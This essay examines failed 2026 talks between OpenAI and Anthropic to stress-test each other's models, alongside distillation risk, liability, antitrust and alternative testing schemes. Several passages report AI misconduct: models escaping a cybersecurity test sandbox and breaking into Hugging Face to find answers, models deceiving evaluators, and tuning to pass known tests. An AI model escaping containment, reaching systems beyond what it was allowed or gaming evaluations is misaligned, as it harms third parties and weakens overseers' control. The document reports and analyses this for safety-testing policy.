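By summer, the two companies had formed an alliance in Washington, according to Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, which also called them "arch enemies whose leaders can't stand each other". The Trump administration was due to finish its rules for evaluating the most capable models by 1 August, and both companies were lobbying for those rules to bind Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as well. They were also working with Google to combat the copying of their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described the three firms sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023.

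In both cases OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating against somebody else. Agreeing to test each other's models is harder, because each company has to expose its own product to the other.

### The unfinished agreement

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* made the negotiations public in September 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the main terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement under which each would test the other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would get API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data.

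According to the Chinese summary, the talks took place "earlier this year". The Information placed them before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. OpenAI disclosed the best known of these in the week of 20 July, so the talks probably took place in the first half of 2026. That range is too wide to show whether they came before or after the quarrel over military work. The quarrel may have helped to end the talks if they were already under way, but if they came later, the companies were still interested in mutual testing even after relations had been very poor.

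The companies apparently got as far as drawing up a contract. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, attributes this to the podcast *The AI Daily Brief*, which added that "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons". The headline of the Chinese summary describes the talks as ongoing, but its text puts them in the past, and The Information's word "neared" also suggests that they had stopped. None of these accounts identifies which company withdrew, if only one did.

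Ehsan suggests his own reasons, including the risk of copying, legal liability and the immediate commercial cost of showing a rival the weaknesses in one's model. He was writing for investors in Microsoft, which has large stakes in both companies, and he cites nobody at either lab. His reasons show why such a deal might fail, and they may well have come up in the negotiations, but they are not evidence of what ended this one.

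No report of a second exercise seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the companies could have tested each other's models without announcing it. There also seems to be no public sign that Anthropic restored OpenAI's general access to Claude. The draft promised OpenAI API access, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI still lacked it. The draft made the same promise to Anthropic, which had kept its access to OpenAI's API in 2025, so the lawyers may only have been listing everything the tests required.

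### What the draft would have changed

The draft covered only released models, which had also been the main limit of the 2025 exercise. The biggest change was that the agreement, if signed, could have given OpenAI's safety testers a legal right to use Claude instead of a spokesman's promise. It could also have supplied the express approval that Anthropic's competing-product clause requires.

It is less clear whether the companies would again have relaxed the safeguards outside their models, as they did in 2025. The reported terms mention only API access and include no promise to publish findings. A private exchange might have been franker than the 2025 reports, but it would have put no public pressure on either company to fix problems.

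The promise not to keep "the other's data" could cover the tested model's answers, the test questions or both. When OpenAI tests Claude, it collects Claude's answers, which it could use for training. Anthropic receives OpenAI's test questions and could train Claude to do well on them without making it any safer.

In 2025, OpenAI's staff could not have caught their automatic grader's errors if they had deleted Claude's answers as soon as the grader finished. A workable contract would probably let the tester keep the transcripts for a fixed period, long enough to check and dispute the results.

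The agreement would have done little about the incident that alarmed people most that summer. OpenAI had given its models a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models found an unknown vulnerability, escaped, inferred that the answers were probably on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and broke into its systems. The weakness lay partly in OpenAI's test environment, which Anthropic could not have examined through an API.

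Even without an agreement, OpenAI's announcement of the incident led Anthropic to review its own records, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests. Prompt public disclosure may be an easier way for rivals to help each other than access to models, at least when the faults are in how labs run their own tests.

### Musk's proposal for testing before release

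Musk wanted to go further than the draft. In July he told *The Economist* that the leading companies should hold a call every few weeks about safety and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company had flagged a problem that the developer was not working to fix (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about threats with one another but not unreleased models, and Musk's company was not a member.

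Musk returned to the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the companies he wanted to include: his own, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers. Musk said that labs currently grade their own homework. He compared a developer to a writer who can no longer see the mistakes in a manuscript, and worried that labs were tuning their models to pass familiar tests. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

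A lab's own tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn after its internal evaluations detected deceptive behaviour, according to Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026). This weakens the claim that labs cannot evaluate their own models, but Musk's argument was about the problems they miss, and catching one doesn't show how many those are.

Testing models before release would have removed the main limit of both the 2025 exercise and the 2026 draft, but it would also have strengthened nearly every objection to mutual testing.

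### Copying by the tester

Distillation needs only a large collection of a model's answers, which safety testers routinely gather. American labs had reason to take the danger seriously in 2026, when Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude. The information-sharing that Bloomberg described was meant to catch customers distilling models in breach of the companies' terms.

The Chinese example shows that rivals will copy through an API if they can, but it is weaker evidence of what a partner would do under a signed contract. OpenAI would be testing from known accounts for an agreed purpose. If Anthropic caught it training on the results, OpenAI would face a claim for breach of contract and lose its access again.

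Refusals and harmful answers, like those OpenAI's jailbreaking tests produced in 2025, would also teach a model little about programming if a competitor trained on them. Sabotage tests like SHADE-Arena carry more risk, because a record of how a model carried out a long task could be useful to a competitor.

The draft relied on deletion to address copying. When his interviewer raised the problem at the summit, Musk suggested using logs to detect it. *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, by 李, reports him saying that every request leaves a record, so attempts at distillation should be easy to spot. This would work best against crude copying, such as a tester sending a hundred thousand programming tasks. It would not show what a tester later did with answers from a legitimate test.

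The two remedies also conflict. Anthropic must keep a log of OpenAI's questions to check for copying, but those questions are the in-house tests that OpenAI might want it to delete. An outside firm could hold the logs and open them only in a dispute, but the companies would need to agree on the firm and on what counts as suspicious.

Neither remedy prevents testers from learning from what they see. If OpenAI's testers notice that Claude handles a certain kind of task unusually well, they can delete every transcript and still tell their colleagues. That knowledge would be much more valuable if the model were unreleased.

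### Liability after a warning

Suppose Anthropic tests a new OpenAI model and warns OpenAI in writing that the model helps users plan a poisoning after a little persuasion. OpenAI considers the test unrealistic and launches the model. Someone later uses it to poison a relative, and the family sues. Their lawyers can produce a letter from an expert competitor as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. In such a case, Musk said, the liability "would be enormous".

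Musk was arguing for mutual testing, so he presumably saw this as an advantage because it would make a company think hard before ignoring a warning. Ehsan sees a disadvantage in the same remark, because a company that volunteers for outside testing creates written evidence against itself while a competitor that refuses does not. A careful lawyer would therefore advise refusing. He concludes that voluntary testing is unstable and that a rule binding everyone would remove the disadvantage.

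That overstates how much a lab gains by refusing, because a company that tests its own models seriously already has internal reports of their faults, and a court could order it to hand them over. The 2025 reports were also written warnings, and the companies chose to publish them. The main difference with a rival's letter is that the developer cannot control its wording or easily dismiss its author as uninformed.

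A rival's warning is also less reliable because the rival profits if the launch is delayed. Anthropic might exaggerate a fault in an OpenAI model or, in good faith, hold it to a stricter standard than Claude. Knowing that OpenAI would be writing about Claude in return would restrain Anthropic somewhat. The 2026 draft would have lowered the stakes by covering only models already on sale, but after a serious warning the developer would still have had to decide whether to withdraw a product.

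### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bars companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements between direct competitors attract the most suspicion, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to be careful about what they promise each other, even when their reasons are good.

OpenAI and Anthropic executives disagreed in public about whether AI companies needed an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. He saw no need for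 an exemption and pointed to aviation, where companies have long helped each other improve safety, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026).

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

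The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not mutual testing. The 2026 draft, as reported, did not require either company to delay a product, raise a price or stay out of a market, and OpenAI and Anthropic had run the 2025 exercise without a waiver. Lehane's position therefore looks reasonable, and his comparison with aviation fits well.

It fits less well once testing comes before release. If Anthropic objects to an OpenAI model and OpenAI then postpones the launch, customers wait longer for a better product because two competitors talked. A safer design would let the tester report its findings but leave the launch date to the developer. The companies would also have to avoid discussing plans and prices. Even so, the lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason for caution, because the plaintiffs have used one company's request for legal clarity as evidence against it.

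### Shutting out smaller companies

Mutual testing could also harm companies that don't take part. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could raise barriers to new competitors without making anyone much safer. Compulsory testing would add a fixed cost to every launch, which a large company can spread over far more customers.

Mutual testing could keep smaller developers out of the market if banks, hospitals or regulators began to demand such test results and no big lab would test the smaller developers' models. A private exchange of results between OpenAI and Anthropic would not do this by itself. The two companies' joint lobbying makes the worry more plausible, although the rivals they wanted the rules to cover, Meta and SpaceXAI, are large companies. Auton AI News reported that the White House accord on AI that followed in late September, which Google, Meta and OpenAI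 backed, also raised concerns about monopoly.

Musk's proposal would partly address this problem by having labs release their safety-testing software as open source, so that small companies could run the same tests as large ones. His long list of participants would also make it less likely that testing would be limited to a few labs. But the list includes Chinese companies, and American labs were already accusing Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which would be harder to control with a wider membership.

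OpenAI and Anthropic still need each other's permission to test GPT and Claude, but they can generally test models with open weights without the developer's permission. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as the best American ones.

### A standards body and outside auditors

A shared standards body could do the testing in place of a rival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one on 14 July 2026, according to Axios. The industry would pay for his "Frontier AI Standards Body" and the federal government would oversee it. It would test models before release. These reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. Google DeepMind was one of the companies Lehane said OpenAI was working with in September, but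 he did not mention Hassabis's proposal in his reported remarks.

Such a body would be less likely than a rival to copy a lab's model, because it would have no competing model to train. Government oversight might also reassure an antitrust court. Labs would still face liability, since a written warning from an official tester would be at least as damaging as one from a competitor. The threat to smaller companies could grow, because the largest labs would be funding a body that might one day decide who could sell a model.

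Outside auditors could also do some of the checking, but OpenAI's record on audits is mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. A company can consistently support voluntary audits and oppose mandatory ones, but it remains free to stop the voluntary audits.

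An outside audit may also examine something different from what OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025. An auditor of internal controls might check that a lab ran its safety tests, recorded the failures and had a responsible person approve the launch. A lab could pass such an audit even if its model still gave dangerous help to a persistent user. A rival's researchers would look for that behaviour with tests the developer had not designed, and they would not depend on the developer for payment, as an auditor it hired would.
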